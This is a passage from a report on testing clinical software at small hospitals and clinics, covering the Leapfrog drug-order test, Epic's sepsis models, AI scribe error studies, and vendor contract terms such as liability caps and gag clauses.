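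Leapfrog's test suits a small hospital because it needs no patient data or analyst. Most hospitals finish in under three hours, and the doctor's part takes about one hour. The hypothetical 25-bed hospital could manage it with the IT manager keeping time and some help from the laboratory, a nurse and whoever registers patients. A two-doctor practice cannot use the test, because it covers only adult inpatients and Leapfrog allows hospitals to use it only as part of its own survey.

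To meet the standard in Leapfrog Group's *Factsheet* (2026), a hospital must enter at least 85% of inpatient drug orders by computer, and its system must warn about at least 60% of the serious errors in the test. Leapfrog Group's *New Leapfrog Hospital Safety Grades Show Significant Improvement in Patient Safety Nationwide* reports that 66% of hospitals met the standard in 2018 and 90% in 2025. That is progress, but a hospital can meet the standard with a system that misses 40% of the serious errors in the test.

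Higher scores probably mean fewer harmed patients, though it is hard to know how many fewer. Co and colleagues cite a study in which each 5% rise in the score went with a 43% fall in preventable harm from drugs. If that ratio held over a 20-point gain, a hospital would prevent about nine-tenths of such harm. This is hard to believe, because the software checks the order but not the pharmacy's work or the nurse's.

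### One drug database in 358 hospitals

Co and colleagues studied Medi-Span, a commercial database sold by the publisher Wolters Kluwer that hospitals use for drug warnings. They randomly chose a test that one hospital had taken in 2018 and ran it directly on Medi-Span, without any hospital's changes and with every possible warning switched on. Medi-Span scored 94%. Among the 358 hospitals that took the test with Medi-Span between 2017 and 2019, the average score was 61.1% in the first year, 65.7% in the second and 68.8% in the third.

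| Kind of dangerous order | Medi-Span with every warning on | Hospitals using it, 2018 average |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Unsafe at the patient's age | 100% | 22% |
| Unsafe with the patient's diagnosis | 100% | 36% |
| Duplicates another drug | 100% | 75% |
| Interacts with another drug | 100% | 78% |
| Daily dose too high | 100% | 80% |
| Single dose too high | 100% | 81% |
| Patient is allergic | 100% | 97% |
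| Wrong route into the body | 50% | 95% |
| All orders | 94% | 66% |
| Orders that could kill | 100% | 81% |

Hospitals using the same database had scores ranging from zero to 100% in every category, so how well it protected patients varied by hospital.

Hospitals did better than the Medi-Span database only on the route by which a drug enters the body. Medi-Span's editors had left out some routes that they thought unlikely, and they are now adding them. Many hospitals don't rely on a warning for this. Vincristine, a cancer drug, must never go into the spine, so some hospitals' systems let doctors order it only as an injection or infusion into a vein. This keeps doctors from choosing the wrong route and adds no alerts.

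Some of the hospitals' low scores come from inaccurate patient records rather than switched-off warnings. Medi-Span can warn that a drug would harm a fetus, but only if the record shows that the patient is pregnant. Most hospitals struggle to keep that field accurate, so turning the warning on is not enough.

The choice of EHR made very little difference to hospitals' scores. Each of the four EHR vendors had customers that scored 34% or lower and customers that scored 89% or higher. Co and colleagues' statistical model, which used the EHR vendor and hospital traits such as size, ownership and location, explained 3.7% of the variation in scores. Without the vendor, it explained 3.6%, so the vendor accounted for about 0.1%. That figure may be a little low, because 77% of the hospitals used the same vendor, which leaves few differences between vendors to measure. In an earlier study of hospitals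 with various drug databases, the vendor accounted for 9.9% of the variation over nine years. On either figure, choosing an EHR carefully would not make up for configuring it carelessly.

Hospitals that belonged to a system did not score higher either, which surprised the researchers. This fits poorly with the federal survey, in which system members were far more likely than independent hospitals to report checking their AI. Scores can also differ widely within one system. In the 2024 test, 17 hospitals that shared an owner, an EHR and a drug database scored between 69% and 93%, and 16 hospitals in another such system scored between 26% and 89%. A head office that tested its main hospital and assumed the rest were similar could be badly wrong about a rural one.

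Only 23 of the hospitals in the study were rural, so it can't show how places like the invented hospital do. Two of the five researchers work for Wolters Kluwer, which has an interest in finding that the problem lies in the hospitals' settings. But the spread between hospitals with identical products is difficult to explain except by their settings, and earlier studies of the same test found a similar spread among customers of a single EHR vendor.

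### Why 94% is not the target

Medi-Span scored 94% with every warning switched on, but no hospital would want to run it that way. A system that warned on every order would catch every dangerous one, but doctors would soon click past the warnings without reading them. Co and colleagues did not report how many needless warnings the product would produce on an ordinary day with every warning on, so their results cannot show whether a hospital that scored 66% was careless or had sensibly accepted a lower score to avoid so many warnings.

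Hospitals make this trade-off through a few settings. They can show only drug interactions above a chosen severity, or only doses that exceed the recommended maximum by a chosen percentage. They can also turn off duplicate-drug warnings for certain classes of drug. Each choice removes some unneeded warnings but may also remove one that would have prevented harm to a patient.

The results for potentially fatal orders are the best evidence that many hospitals had silenced too many warnings, or had broken something without noticing. Nobody would silence a warning about a fatal order to save doctors' time, yet the average hospital missed about one in five such orders in 2018. The 14 hospitals on one EHR caught 36.5% in 2017 and 95.7% two years later. Hospitals that retake the test tend to improve. Co and colleagues take this as a sign that hospitals act on the results, but some may also have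 become better at taking the test.

Doctors' opinions of a system are a poor substitute for testing it. *Inpatient EHR User Experience and Hospital EHR Safety Performance* (Classen, Longhurst et al., 2023) compared the Leapfrog scores of 112 hospitals with a survey of 5,689 of their doctors. The scores averaged 67% and ranged from 30% to 97%. Doctors who rated their EHR one point higher on a five-point scale worked in hospitals that scored about 1.1 points higher out of 100. The link was statistically significant but far too small to identify a hospital scoring 30%.

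### The first Epic sepsis model

Drug warnings follow fixed rules, so an expert can write down the right answers before a test. A sepsis alert predicts whether a patient will develop sepsis, so testing it means waiting to see which patients do.

Epic released its first sepsis model in 2018, and hundreds of hospitals adopted it. The company reported an area under the curve of 0.76 to 0.83, where 0.5 is no better than chance. In 2021 researchers at the University of Michigan published *External Validation of a Widely Implemented Proprietary Sepsis Prediction Model*, which covered 38,455 stays in their own hospital and found an area under the curve of 0.63. At a cut-off score of 6, the model flagged 6,971 stays (18%), of which 843 (about 12%) involved sepsis. It missed the other 1,709 sepsis cases, two-thirds of the total.

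Doctors were already treating many of the sepsis cases the model did catch. It flagged 183 patients with sepsis who had not received antibiotics in time, and staff would have had to look at about 38 flagged patients to find each one.

The University of Michigan's *Popular sepsis prediction tool less accurate than claimed* explains much of the gap between the two figures. Epic had used billing codes to decide who had sepsis, although hospitals differ in how they bill for it. It had also dated the start of sepsis from the moment a clinician acted, for instance by ordering antibiotics. Clinicians miss some cases, so a model built this way learns to predict the ones they have already spotted. Karandeep Singh, who worked on the study, said that Epic's definition of sepsis was of little use to a hospital, not that its calculations were wrong. A buyer who read "0.76 to 0.83" in a brochure could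 not have known this without asking how Epic decided which patients had sepsis and when it began.

Epic disputed the findings. Jercich, in *Research suggests Epic Sepsis Model is lacking in predictive power*, quotes its argument that the researchers had chosen a low cut-off, suited to a team that wants to flag as many possible cases as it can, and had skipped the tuning that a hospital would do. The first point doesn't help Epic much, because a cut-off of 6 was within the range that it recommended. A higher one would have reduced the false alarms, but the model would have missed even more cases than the two-thirds it already missed. The area under the curve covers every cut-off, so choosing a different one would not have changed it. The point about tuning has more force, but it means that the figure in the brochure described a product that the customer still had to tune.

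### The second version

Epic released a second version in 2022. It uses a different method, and a hospital can retrain it on its own past patients. Wong and colleagues ran the old version in the background alongside the new one at four health systems, so both scored the same patients. The new version did better at every site and every cut-off. Two other teams have since tested it elsewhere. *Performance of a Sepsis Prediction Model Across Different Sepsis Definitions* (Dutta, McMurry and colleagues, 2026) reports a test at Mass General Brigham, a large health system in Massachusetts. The other team, at Tufts Medicine near Boston, used the model as Epic supplies it.

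| Version and test | Area under the curve | Flagged patients who had sepsis |
| --- | --- | --- |
| First, Epic's own figure | 0.76–0.83 | not given |
| First, Michigan, 2018–19 | 0.63 | 12% |
| First, four health systems | 0.65–0.84 | 7–14% |
| Second, same four systems, retrained locally | 0.82–0.92 | 13–26% |
| Second, Mass General Brigham, retrained locally | 0.89 | 20% |
| Second, Tufts, as supplied | 0.86 | 14.5% |

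In the last four rows, the cut-off caught about 60% of cases. Michigan's cut-off caught 33%, which makes the first version look better in that row than it should. Even so, most of the patients that the second version flags do not have sepsis. At Mass General Brigham, no more than half of flagged patients had sepsis at any cut-off.

Many hospitals have not moved to the better version. Epic reported in August 2025 that 95 organisations, with a total of 731 hospitals, used the second version, while more than 100 organisations still used the first. By then, four years had passed since the Michigan study, and Epic had been offering a replacement for three years.

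The Tufts result in *Patient Versus Prediction-Level Evaluation of a Dynamic Clinical Prediction Model of Sepsis* matters most for a small buyer, which is unlikely to have the data for retraining. Mass General Brigham retrained the model on about 250,000 past hospital visits. Tufts did not retrain it and set the cut-off at 25, Epic's suggested starting point. The model caught 62% of sepsis cases at Tufts, and its area under the curve fell within the range of the retrained versions. That is reassuring, but the figures come from different sets of patients, so the comparison does not isolate the effect of retraining. None of the three Tufts hospitals is a small rural one.

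In the Tufts study, alerts that fired in time came a median of only two hours before sepsis began. Among patients who never developed sepsis, the alert flagged about 32% of those over 69, compared with under 1% of those younger than 34. A rural hospital with mostly elderly patients should therefore expect a higher rate of false alarms than the study's overall rate.

The study also tested silencing the alert for eight hours after it fires, which Wong and colleagues had found to reduce the number of alerts. With silencing on, and every prediction judged separately, the area under the curve fell from 0.62 to 0.53, hardly better than chance. This is probably because patients who later develop sepsis often set off an early false alarm. If the alert fires at eight in the morning and the patient starts to deteriorate at two in the afternoon, the software cannot alert staff again until four. Silencing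 may therefore block the alerts that matter, and a hospital administrator can turn it on with one setting.

### What counts as sepsis

Dutta and colleagues tested the same model on 198,494 hospital visits against each of three official definitions of sepsis. Researchers mostly use Sepsis-3, Medicare uses SEP-1 to grade hospitals, and the US Centers for Disease Control and Prevention uses the Adult Sepsis Event to track the disease. In the table below, the first three columns of figures cover the whole system, and the last two cover its two critical access hospitals. The final column estimates how long one such hospital would take to see 100 cases, the minimum that Collins and colleagues recommend for a sound test.

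| Definition | Cases | Area under the curve | Flagged patients who had sepsis | Cases at the two critical access hospitals | Time for one of them to see 100 |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Sepsis-3 | 5,832 | 0.89 | 11.4% | 102 | about 11 months |
| Adult Sepsis Event | 3,881 | 0.85 | 5.9% | 31 | about 3 years |
| SEP-1 | 2,366 | 0.94 | 6.8% | 19 | about 5 years |

The estimates in the last column assume that the two hospitals saw equal numbers of cases and that the pace of the study's five and a half months continued. The percentages of flagged patients who had sepsis are lower than the 20% in the earlier table because the researchers here chose a cut-off that caught more of the cases (82% under Sepsis-3) but also raised more false alarms.

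The model has its highest area under the curve when sepsis is defined by SEP-1, but under that definition barely one in fifteen flagged patients had sepsis. Depending on the definition, a vendor could truthfully report an area under the curve of 0.94 or 0.85 for the same software in the same hospitals. A small buyer who asks only one question about a sepsis model's accuracy should ask which definition of sepsis was used.

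Of the hospitals in these studies, the two critical access hospitals are the most like the invented one. The model ranked their patients about as well as those of the large academic hospitals (0.89 against 0.88 under Sepsis-3). But sepsis was much rarer at the critical access hospitals, at 0.9% of visits against 3.9%, and a measure that reflects the accuracy of the alerts was about half as high. These two hospitals also benefited from a parent organisation that retrained the model on a quarter of a million visits. How soon such a hospital could check the model for itself depends on the definition of sepsis. Under Sepsis-3, counting every emergency visit, it would have enough cases within a year. Under the definition Medicare uses to grade it, it would have to wait about as long as the invented hospital, which has 20 cases a year.

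None of these tests shows that patients do better. Dutta and colleagues found only one study that linked the model to fewer deaths, and it covered the first version. It reported 44% lower odds of dying from sepsis in hospital after the alert went live. But the study identified cases from billing codes, and hospitals that launch an alert often start to notice milder sepsis, which lowers the death rate among recorded cases even if no more patients survive.

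### What doctors find in a scribe's notes

Tests of AI scribes do not depend on an official definition that could be disputed. In the pilot at the University of California, Davis, Taylor and colleagues had doctors rate 356 of 7,545 draft notes. The doctors found omissions in 18% of the notes they rated, invented information in 11.5%, and information included by mistake in 9.3%, such as a spouse's anxiety medication listed as the patient's. They found bias in four notes and had no complaint about 68%.

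Nineteen notes, or 5.3%, contained an error that a doctor scored 4 or 5 on a scale of potential harm from 0 to 5. If the rated notes were typical, about 400 of the 7,545 drafts had such an error before a doctor read them. Allowing for chance alone, the true share could be about 3% to 8%.

The share of words a doctor changes in a note may reflect the doctor's taste in prose more than the scribe's mistakes. Taylor and colleagues hope this share, which the vendor can calculate for every note, will be an easy way to spot trouble, but their own data give reason to doubt it. The ear, nose and throat doctors gave a perfect score to all 26 notes they rated, yet they typically changed 34% of the words in the notes with editing data. Family doctors changed about 8%, and individual doctors' averages ranged from under 2% to 69%. A sudden change in one doctor's editing would still be worth checking.

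The wording of the form also affects what a clinic learns. *Ambient AI Scribe Implementation in an Ambulatory Setting* describes a Hawaii pilot in which 79 clinicians produced more than 25,600 notes with a scribe and rated 494 of them for accuracy, thoroughness and tone on a five-point scale. They gave 86.6% of the rated notes one of the top two marks for accuracy and 82.5% for thoroughness. A clinic with these results would know that its doctors were content but not whether the scribe tends to invent diagnoses or drop allergies, which the clinic needs to know to train them. The Davis form took no longer to fill in than such a survey would and produced a list of real errors.

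Doctors' own ratings may also miss subtler harm. Coiera and Fraile-Navarro cite a system called Y-KNOT. Experts rated its drafts favourably overall, but judged that about one in six of its pre-anaesthetic assessments would have made clinical decisions worse.

### What sixty cases can show

Most small buyers will never run a study like these, but they can count cases of what they are looking for. How much they learn depends on how common those cases are.

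Take a hospital that has gathered 60 sepsis cases, which at 20 a year means three years of records, and finds that its alert caught 42 of them. That is a sensitivity of 70%. To see how far chance could have moved the figure, a statistician calculates its standard error:

√(0.70 × 0.30 ÷ 60) ≈ 0.06

The true value probably lies within about two standard errors of the estimate. With a small correction for samples of this size, the 95% range runs from about 57% to 80%. If the vendor advertised 80%, the hospital cannot say that the claim was wrong. It also cannot rule out a sensitivity below 60%, which would mean that the alert misses more than two in five patients with the condition.

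Quadrupling the number of cases only halves the width of the range. To estimate the figure to within five percentage points either way, the hospital would need about 320 cases, which would take 16 years to collect.

Clean results are easier to misread. Suppose a clinic checks 60 of its scribe's notes and finds no serious errors. If the true error rate is p, the chance of 60 clean notes in a row is (1 − p)⁶⁰, which falls to 5% when p is about 5%. The clinic can therefore be fairly confident that fewer than one note in twenty has a serious error, but it can't conclude anything stronger. More generally, by the rule of three, the highest plausible error rate after n clean results is about 3 ÷ n.

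By the rule of three, supporting a rate of one serious error in 100,000 notes, like the one a vendor advertised before the Texas attorney general challenged it, requires checking about 300,000 notes and finding no serious errors. A two-doctor practice that writes 9,000 notes a year would need 33 years to produce that many. Entering the ratings alone would take more than 3,000 hours at the 38 seconds each that the Davis doctors took. A small buyer cannot test such a claim, but it can reasonably ask how the vendor tested it.

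Small samples are more likely to reveal common problems than rare ones. If a scribe leaves something out of 18% of its notes, as the Davis doctors found, a sample of 20 notes has a 98% chance of including at least one with an omission. If 5.3% of notes have a serious error, a sample of 60 has a 96% chance of including one. So 60 clean notes would be good evidence that a clinic's scribe does better than the one at Davis, but far from proof that it is safe.

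Detecting a change in the error rate takes more work. To have an 80% chance of noticing that an update had raised the rate of serious errors from 5% to 10%, a clinic would need to check about 430 notes from before the update and 430 from after it. A busy practice writes that many in a few weeks, but few would check them all, and none could do so after every update.

### Planted errors

The Leapfrog test avoids these calculations because its writers decide in advance which orders are dangerous. A 25-bed hospital can enter the same ten test patients as a 600-bed hospital and learn as much. Entering each order once is usually enough because the rules in an EHR are fixed. If a known drug interaction triggers no warning, the pharmacist knows which setting to check.

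An IT manager can also use an invented patient to test parts of a sepsis alert. The manager could enter a patient with a high fever and falling blood pressure, then see whether the score rises, whether the alert reaches the nurse's screen and whether the cut-off is still the one the hospital set. Before Mass General Brigham could run the model, staff had to match each of its inputs to the right field in their own records, and a test patient would expose a wrong match. The test would not show how accurate the model is, because the tester is likely to invent an obvious case of sepsis rather than the cases that matter, which are not obvious.

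Planted errors suit tests of AI scribes better than tests of sepsis models. In *Propagation of Interpreter Errors by Ambient AI Scribes* (Rabotin, Aguilar and colleagues, 2026), three Spanish-speaking medical students acted out five consultations as patient, doctor and interpreter. The interpreter made 20 deliberate mistakes, such as leaving out that a child wheezed at night. The researchers played the recordings to two commercial scribes. Eleven of the mistakes reached one scribe's notes, and 12 reached the other's.

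Most of the errors came from the translation of what patients said. The scribes repeated 80% and 100% of the interpreter's mistakes in translating patients, but only 30% and 20% of the mistakes in translating the doctor. One scribe sometimes used the patient's own Spanish instead of the interpreter's translation, and so recorded the wheeze.

A scribe that passes on few of an interpreter's errors can still leave patients at risk. In one scene the doctor said to take a painkiller every six hours and the interpreter told the patient every four. Both scribes wrote six, and the study counted that as a success. The note matched what the doctor said, but the patient went home with different instructions, which the record didn't show. The comparison also lacks a human baseline. A doctor who spoke no Spanish would have written down whatever the interpreter said, including every mistake about the patient's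 symptoms.

With 20 planted errors, a result of 11 has an uncertainty range of about 34% to 74%, so the study cannot show which scribe is better. Using five scripts and three actors, it did find a kind of failure that clinic staff and patients would be unlikely to notice.

A small clinic could copy the method with scripts based on mistakes that doctors have already caught. Several could come from the Davis pilot: the patient mentions a drug that the spouse takes; the doctor says to have blood drawn a week before the next visit, which the scribe turned into a week from now; and the doctor tells the patient to continue a treatment only if a condition is met, which the note left out. Two staff members could read five such scripts aloud in an hour and compare the drafts with what they had said. They should read each script several times, since a scribe's wording varies. A school could test software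 that flags AI-written essays by submitting essays that pupils wrote by hand in a supervised room. If it submitted 60 and the software flagged none, the rate of false accusations could still be as high as 5% by the rule of three.

Tests with planted errors cannot measure how often errors occur in real work, because the result depends on which errors the test writer chose. They also miss any kind of error that nobody thought to plant. Leapfrog bases its test orders on real cases of harm and revises them as guidelines change. A clinic writing its own scripts would have to do this work alone.

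Co and colleagues want hospitals to test AI that supports drug ordering in the same way as Leapfrog tests today's software, at least once a year and perhaps more often. They expect AI to vary more between hospitals than fixed rules do, because its performance depends on local data and can drift. AI scribes may need testing more than once a year. Rabotin and colleagues ran their recordings in August 2025 and warn that vendors update such models often and without notice, so the same scripts might produce different notes today. A clinic that retests only when a vendor announces an update might therefore miss changes.

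## What vendors promise and what their contracts say

The contract between a vendor and a buyer mostly determines whether the vendor has to announce updates. It also governs who pays if the software contributes to an injury and, in some cases, whether the buyer may tell anyone about it. American hospitals learned how much these terms matter when they bought electronic health record systems, and many of the same terms have reappeared in AI contracts.

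### The clinician as the safety net

EHR vendors used two kinds of contract term to avoid paying for harm. A hold-harmless clause commits the buyer not to hold the vendor responsible. Under an indemnity, which some vendors required, the hospital promises to cover the vendor's losses from certain claims.

Suppose a fault in the invented hospital's EHR hides an allergy warning. A patient has a severe reaction, sues the hospital and wins $1 million, and everyone accepts that the software was 60% to blame. Without special contract terms, the hospital could try to recover $600,000 from the vendor. Under a hold-harmless clause, the hospital would bear the whole cost. If the patient also sued the vendor, an indemnity clause could require the hospital to pay the vendor's damages and legal fees. State law and insurance would change these amounts.

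In 2009 Ross Koppel, who had led the 2005 study of drug ordering, and David Kreda, a software designer, attacked these terms in the medical journal *JAMA*. According to a summary by Penn Medicine, Koppel's employer, they argued that vendors were virtually "liability-free". Vendors justified this with the learned intermediary doctrine in American drug law, under which a manufacturer can usually meet its duty to warn patients by warning the prescribing doctor. By analogy, they argued that software vendors do not practise medicine, so the doctor, nurse or pharmacist using the software should catch its mistakes.

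One weakness of the analogy is that the doctrine protects a drug company only if it has adequately warned the doctor. A doctor who knows that a drug can damage the kidneys can test the patient's kidneys, but nobody warns a doctor that the software sometimes drops an allergy alert. Koppel and Kreda gave that example, along with software that confused pounds and kilograms when calculating doses. In another case, a trauma team noticed that a program had miscalculated the pressure inside patients' skulls. If the team had missed the error, the hospital would have been responsible.

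Koppel and Kreda thought vendors should not be liable for harm from misuse or from medical circumstances that nobody could have known in advance. They wanted professional societies to condemn blanket hold-harmless clauses, the bodies that inspect hospitals to have more power over contract terms, and Congress to set safety duties for vendors as it had for car makers.

*Challenges in ethics, safety, best practices, and oversight regarding HIT vendors* (Goodman, Berner and colleagues, 2011) reports the findings of a task force of the American Medical Informatics Association, the professional society for people who work with health data. Its eight members included employees of GE Healthcare and Siemens, which both sold health software. The task force found that some vendors made hospitals indemnify them for malpractice claims even when the hospital had done nothing to cause the injury. It accepted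 that vendors might have valid concerns about liability but held that patient safety should come first.

CAP Today's *Hold harmless clauses in health care IT contracts* (2011) describes a mixed response to the association's view that hold-harmless clauses were unethical. Bruce Friedman, a retired professor of pathology, agreed that the clauses moved too much responsibility to hospitals but thought this was a business matter that ethicists would only confuse. Allen Wilson, an executive at the laboratory software company ClinLab, defended the clauses. He said ClinLab's software runs on other companies' operating systems, servers and networks, so even a perfect program could fail for reasons outside ClinLab's control.

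Nobody could say how common the clauses were, because the contracts were confidential. Koppel told CAP Today that legal settlements also hid the evidence, because the hospital and the vendor both wanted the mistake kept quiet and the patient's family had to sign a non-disclosure agreement to receive the money.

### Clauses that kept faults quiet

The learned intermediary argument is weaker still if the contract forbids one hospital to tell another about a fault. In 2015 Politico obtained 11 EHR contracts between hospitals and six large vendors, including Epic, Cerner and eClinicalWorks. Healthcare Dive reports that ten of them had clauses that could stop the hospital from disclosing problems with the software. Eleven contracts are too few to show how common such clauses were across the market, and WBUR (2019) noted that there was still no official count.

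Vendors of electronic health records (EHRs) replied that the "gag clauses" in their contracts protected only their intellectual property and that they rarely used them, according to Becker's Hospital Review's *Investigation reveals 'gag clauses' built into Epic, Cerner, Allscripts EHR contracts*. RealClearHealth's *Overcoming Contractual Barriers To EHR Research* (2015) reports that lawyers who had negotiated hundreds of EHR contracts had seen none that banned criticism as such. Doctors could complain in public, but they could get into trouble for revealing confidential material or the vendor's intellectual property.

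This defence leaves a large problem, because the best evidence of a confusing screen is a picture of it, and the vendor owns the screen's design. David Classen, who worked on a 2011 Institute of Medicine report about health software, told Politico that insiders considered the confidentiality and intellectual property clauses the biggest barriers to reporting harm. A hospital's lawyer who read such a clause might well advise silence even if the vendor had never sued anyone.

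Federal officials opposed the clauses in 2015 but had no power to act against them. Congress gave them that power in the 2016 law that also required vendors to test their software in real settings, and ONC implemented it in a 2020 rule. The rule, eCFR's *§ 170.403 Communications*, gives the strongest protection to safety reports. A vendor may not restrict anyone from telling a government agency, an accreditor or a patient safety organisation about a hazard in its product, even if the report contains confidential information. Users have slightly less freedom when they write to another hospital or to the public. For example, the vendor may limit screenshots to the number needed to explain the problem and may forbid disclosure of parts of the software that users do not see.

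Since 30 June 2020, vendors have not been allowed to put broader restrictions in new contracts. They must remove such restrictions from older contracts at the next renewal or amendment and, until then, tell customers every year that they will not enforce them. *Communication Condition of Certification Notice*, from the EHR vendor ModMed, is one such message. The rule gave a two-doctor practice the same freedom to speak as the largest health system, without having to negotiate or hire a lawyer.

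ONC's *The Communications Condition of Certification* (2022) explains that the rule covers only certified health software. The invented hospital could therefore report a fault in its certified EHR's sepsis alert, but it might have no right to report one in an AI scribe from a company that sells no certified product. A buyer of that scribe should check the contract for a non-disclosure clause before signing.

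The ban has also had little visible effect on what researchers publish. The American Medical Association's *Can physicians openly discuss EHR issues?* cites a 2023 study by Ratwani and two colleagues, which found screenshots in 7.6% of journal articles about EHR usability and safety before the ban and 7.5% after it. The share of articles that would have benefited from a screenshot had nearly doubled. The association thinks that health system leaders, vendors and journal editors need to know the rule better. The study does not show whether hospitals now send more safety reports to agencies, the kind of communication the rule protects most.

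### Promises about accuracy

AI contracts are usually as private as EHR contracts, so most of what outsiders know comes from the law firms that negotiate them and from the standard terms that some AI companies publish. Law firms see the contracts of clients who can afford to hire them, and they have some reason to stress the risks because they earn fees by reviewing contracts. But their accounts agree on the main points.

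A buyer usually starts from the vendor's advertised accuracy. ONC's *EHR Contracts Untangled* (2016), a guide written with experienced health technology lawyers, warns that most EHR contracts limit the parties' rights to what the contract itself describes. Claims in a brochure or demonstration do not bind the vendor unless the contract repeats them as a warranty, a binding statement about what the product will do. If the invented hospital bought its sepsis alert because a brochure gave its sensitivity as 80%, it might have no claim against the vendor when the alert caught only half the cases.

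Epstein Becker Green's *Essential Checklist* explains that most AI vendors explicitly disclaim the accuracy of outputs because generative AI is unpredictable. For small practices, Physicians Practice's *What to know before your practice commits to an AI tool* (2026) calls broad disclaimers "standard" and points out that in most states the doctor remains responsible for any recommendation that reaches a patient. Lawyers advise buyers to ask for specific performance measures instead of a general promise of accuracy. ArentFox Schiff's *AI Service Agreements in Health Care* includes a sample clause in which the vendor warrants that its outputs will meet attached benchmarks and remains liable if they do not.

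A warranted error rate would help a small buyer less than it seems to, because the buyer would normally have to prove that the vendor broke the promise. Suppose the vendor of an AI scribe warrants that no more than 5% of draft notes will contain a serious error. A clinic checks 60 notes and finds five with serious errors, or 8.3%. Allowing for chance, the true rate could be from about 4% to 18%, so the vendor could plausibly reply that its product meets the 5% limit. The clinic would be better off with a promise it can check in an hour, such as that the scribe will pass an agreed set of scripted consultations, or with a clause requiring the vendor to share its own recent test results.

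### Caps and indemnities

Even a vendor that accepts responsibility usually limits how much it will pay. ConductAtlas, an online archive of companies' terms, quotes a clause from the AI company Cohere that limits each side's total liability to the fees for the previous 12 months, and one from Anthropic that excludes indirect losses such as lost profits. Lawyers could argue about whether the damages a hospital pays to an injured patient count as indirect losses.

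Suppose the hospital's scribe, which costs $30,000 a year, leaves an allergy out of a note, and the patient wins $1 million. If the vendor was 60% at fault and the contract had a cap like Cohere's, the hospital could recover at most $30,000 of the vendor's $600,000 share. Under the same terms, a two-doctor practice that pays $300 a month for each doctor could recover at most $7,200. Smaller customers have lower caps, even though the injury costs the patient just as much. ArentFox Schiff reports that some buyers negotiate higher caps, or "supercaps", for patient harm and other serious risks, which helps buyers with bargaining power.

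Buyers misjudge the indemnity more often than any other term, because a contract can contain a generous one that doesn't cover harm to patients. AI vendors routinely promise to defend customers against claims that the product infringes a copyright or patent, but a clinic is much more likely to face a claim over a wrong dose. Some vendors now offer broader cover for claims about outputs, such as defamation or breach of privacy, but ArentFox Schiff notes that these offers often have exclusions.

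The usual exclusions could remove protection from a hospital that has done what safety experts recommend. Vendors typically resist responsibility for outputs when the customer has modified, customised or fine-tuned the model (retrained it on additional data). Yet Epic lets hospitals retrain its second sepsis model, and every hospital has to choose a cut-off. Vendors also exclude use outside the agreed purpose and use with software they have not approved. A small hospital should ask whether its configuration would count as a modification and get the answer in writing.

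Contracts can also require the customer to indemnify the vendor. One of ArentFox Schiff's sample terms does this only for claims that arise solely from the customer's own data, which makes it narrower than the old clauses in electronic health record (EHR) contracts. Colorado has legislated against some indemnities in AI contracts.

Morgan Lewis, another law firm, recommends dividing liability by cause. The causes it lists are a flaw in the model's design, a failure to connect the model properly to the EHR, bad data from the hospital, use for the wrong purpose, and a vendor's failure to send an update or a warning. This is fairer than making either side pay for everything, but someone has to establish the cause, and staff at a small site often cannot tell a product fault from a wrong setting. A written list of settings and a saved copy of the scribe's draft would become the clinic's evidence,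 and both are useful for safety anyway.

These promises are worth only what the vendor can pay. Dan Silverboard, a health care lawyer, told a medical magazine that most investment in health AI goes to start-ups, many with short track records. ArentFox Schiff and Morgan Lewis therefore advise buyers to require insurance. A certificate of insurance is one of the few protections a buyer can check without technical skill.

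### Audits, updates and renewals

Lawyers also tell buyers to ask for access to performance data and the right to audit the vendor's compliance. A right to audit is of little use to a hospital with no auditor. A plain quarterly report covering its own site would help more, giving the number of alerts, the share that nurses dismissed and any change of version. The hospital should specify this report before it signs, since it was hard to get editing data from the vendor in the Davis pilot.

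Epstein Becker Green advises customers to seek the right to approve significant changes to an algorithm, and ArentFox Schiff's sample clause requires the customer's written approval before the vendor replaces the underlying language model. A large hospital that runs its own copy of the software might get these terms. A company that serves thousands of clinics from one system cannot let each clinic choose its version, and a clinic that refused an update might keep a fault the update would have fixed.

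Notice of changes is a more modest demand, but standard terms may not provide enough of it. Under its services agreement for businesses, OpenAI can update its services periodically. It promises to email the customer if an update "materially reduces" what the service can do, and the customer then has five business days to respond. A new model that writes more fluent notes but invents symptoms more often would not obviously reduce the service's functions, so a clinic might not be told about it.

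Some buyers get AI through a product update without choosing it. *Hidden Risks in Medical Technology Contracts* (Suchyta, 2026) describes vendors that add AI to existing products under contracts that predate it, and call it an enhancement. Nurses may then rely on a score that nobody at the hospital has tested, and the contract may not specify who is responsible for it. Suchyta is particularly concerned about "evergreen" clauses, which renew a contract automatically unless the customer gives notice in time. A customer that misses the notice date loses its best chance to renegotiate liability, use of its data and price. A clinic can avoid some of this by putting the notice date in its calendar and asking the vendor each year what it has added.

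### What AI companies require of their customers

Many vendors build their products on another company's model. The model's developer sets usage policies for its own customers, and the vendor may pass these on to the clinic. They matter even if the clinic never reads them, because an indemnity may cover only "authorised" uses.

The central rule for medicine is that a professional must check the output. Baker Donelson's *OpenAI Updates Usage Policies* describes OpenAI's ban on using its tools for tailored legal or medical advice "without appropriate involvement by a licensed professional". Anthropic announced similar revisions in August 2025 that also stressed human oversight. OpenAI's *Service Terms* are stricter in the section on ChatGPT for Healthcare, a product for medical organisations. The user must always verify the information, must not rely "primarily or solely" on it in decisions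 about a patient, and must not use it to analyse medical images or signals such as heart traces.

Bloomberg Government's *ChatGPT Terms Act as Liability Shield for Doling Out Legal Advice* describes disclaimers of this kind as a way for OpenAI, Google and Anthropic to shift liability to users. The disclaimers also serve safety, since doctors should check an AI's advice, and a developer that knows nothing about the patient has good reason to require that check. But they revive the learned intermediary argument in a form that demands more of clinicians, because clinicians have now agreed in advance to catch the errors.

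The British survey of general practitioners suggests that doctors do not always do that. A vendor could cite an unedited note as evidence that the doctor had not checked it, even if the doctor had read it and found nothing to change. A rule that every output must be verified also assumes that it can be. A doctor who was in the room can check a scribe's note, but cannot check a sepsis score in the same way, because the correct answer may not be known for hours.

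Customers take on more duties when the software acts by itself. ConductAtlas reports that OpenAI's terms of September 2026 required users of its autonomous agents to set limits for them, monitor them and take responsibility for their transactions. A small firm that lets an agent order supplies would have to supervise it like a junior employee, though firms often buy agents to avoid that work.

Staff can also enter into such agreements without their employer. Under OpenAI's *Teacher Access Terms*, a teacher who uses ChatGPT for Teachers contracts directly with the company and accepts provisions for settling disputes by arbitration, a private alternative to court. Staff at a school that has bought nothing may therefore be personally bound by terms that no one at the school has read.

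### Advertised accuracy and what buyers got back

A vendor can advertise high accuracy and disclaim accuracy in its contract. In 2024 and 2025, the Texas attorney general and the Federal Trade Commission (FTC), the US consumer-protection agency, settled four cases over vendors' advertising.

| Company | What it claimed | What officials alleged | What buyers got |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
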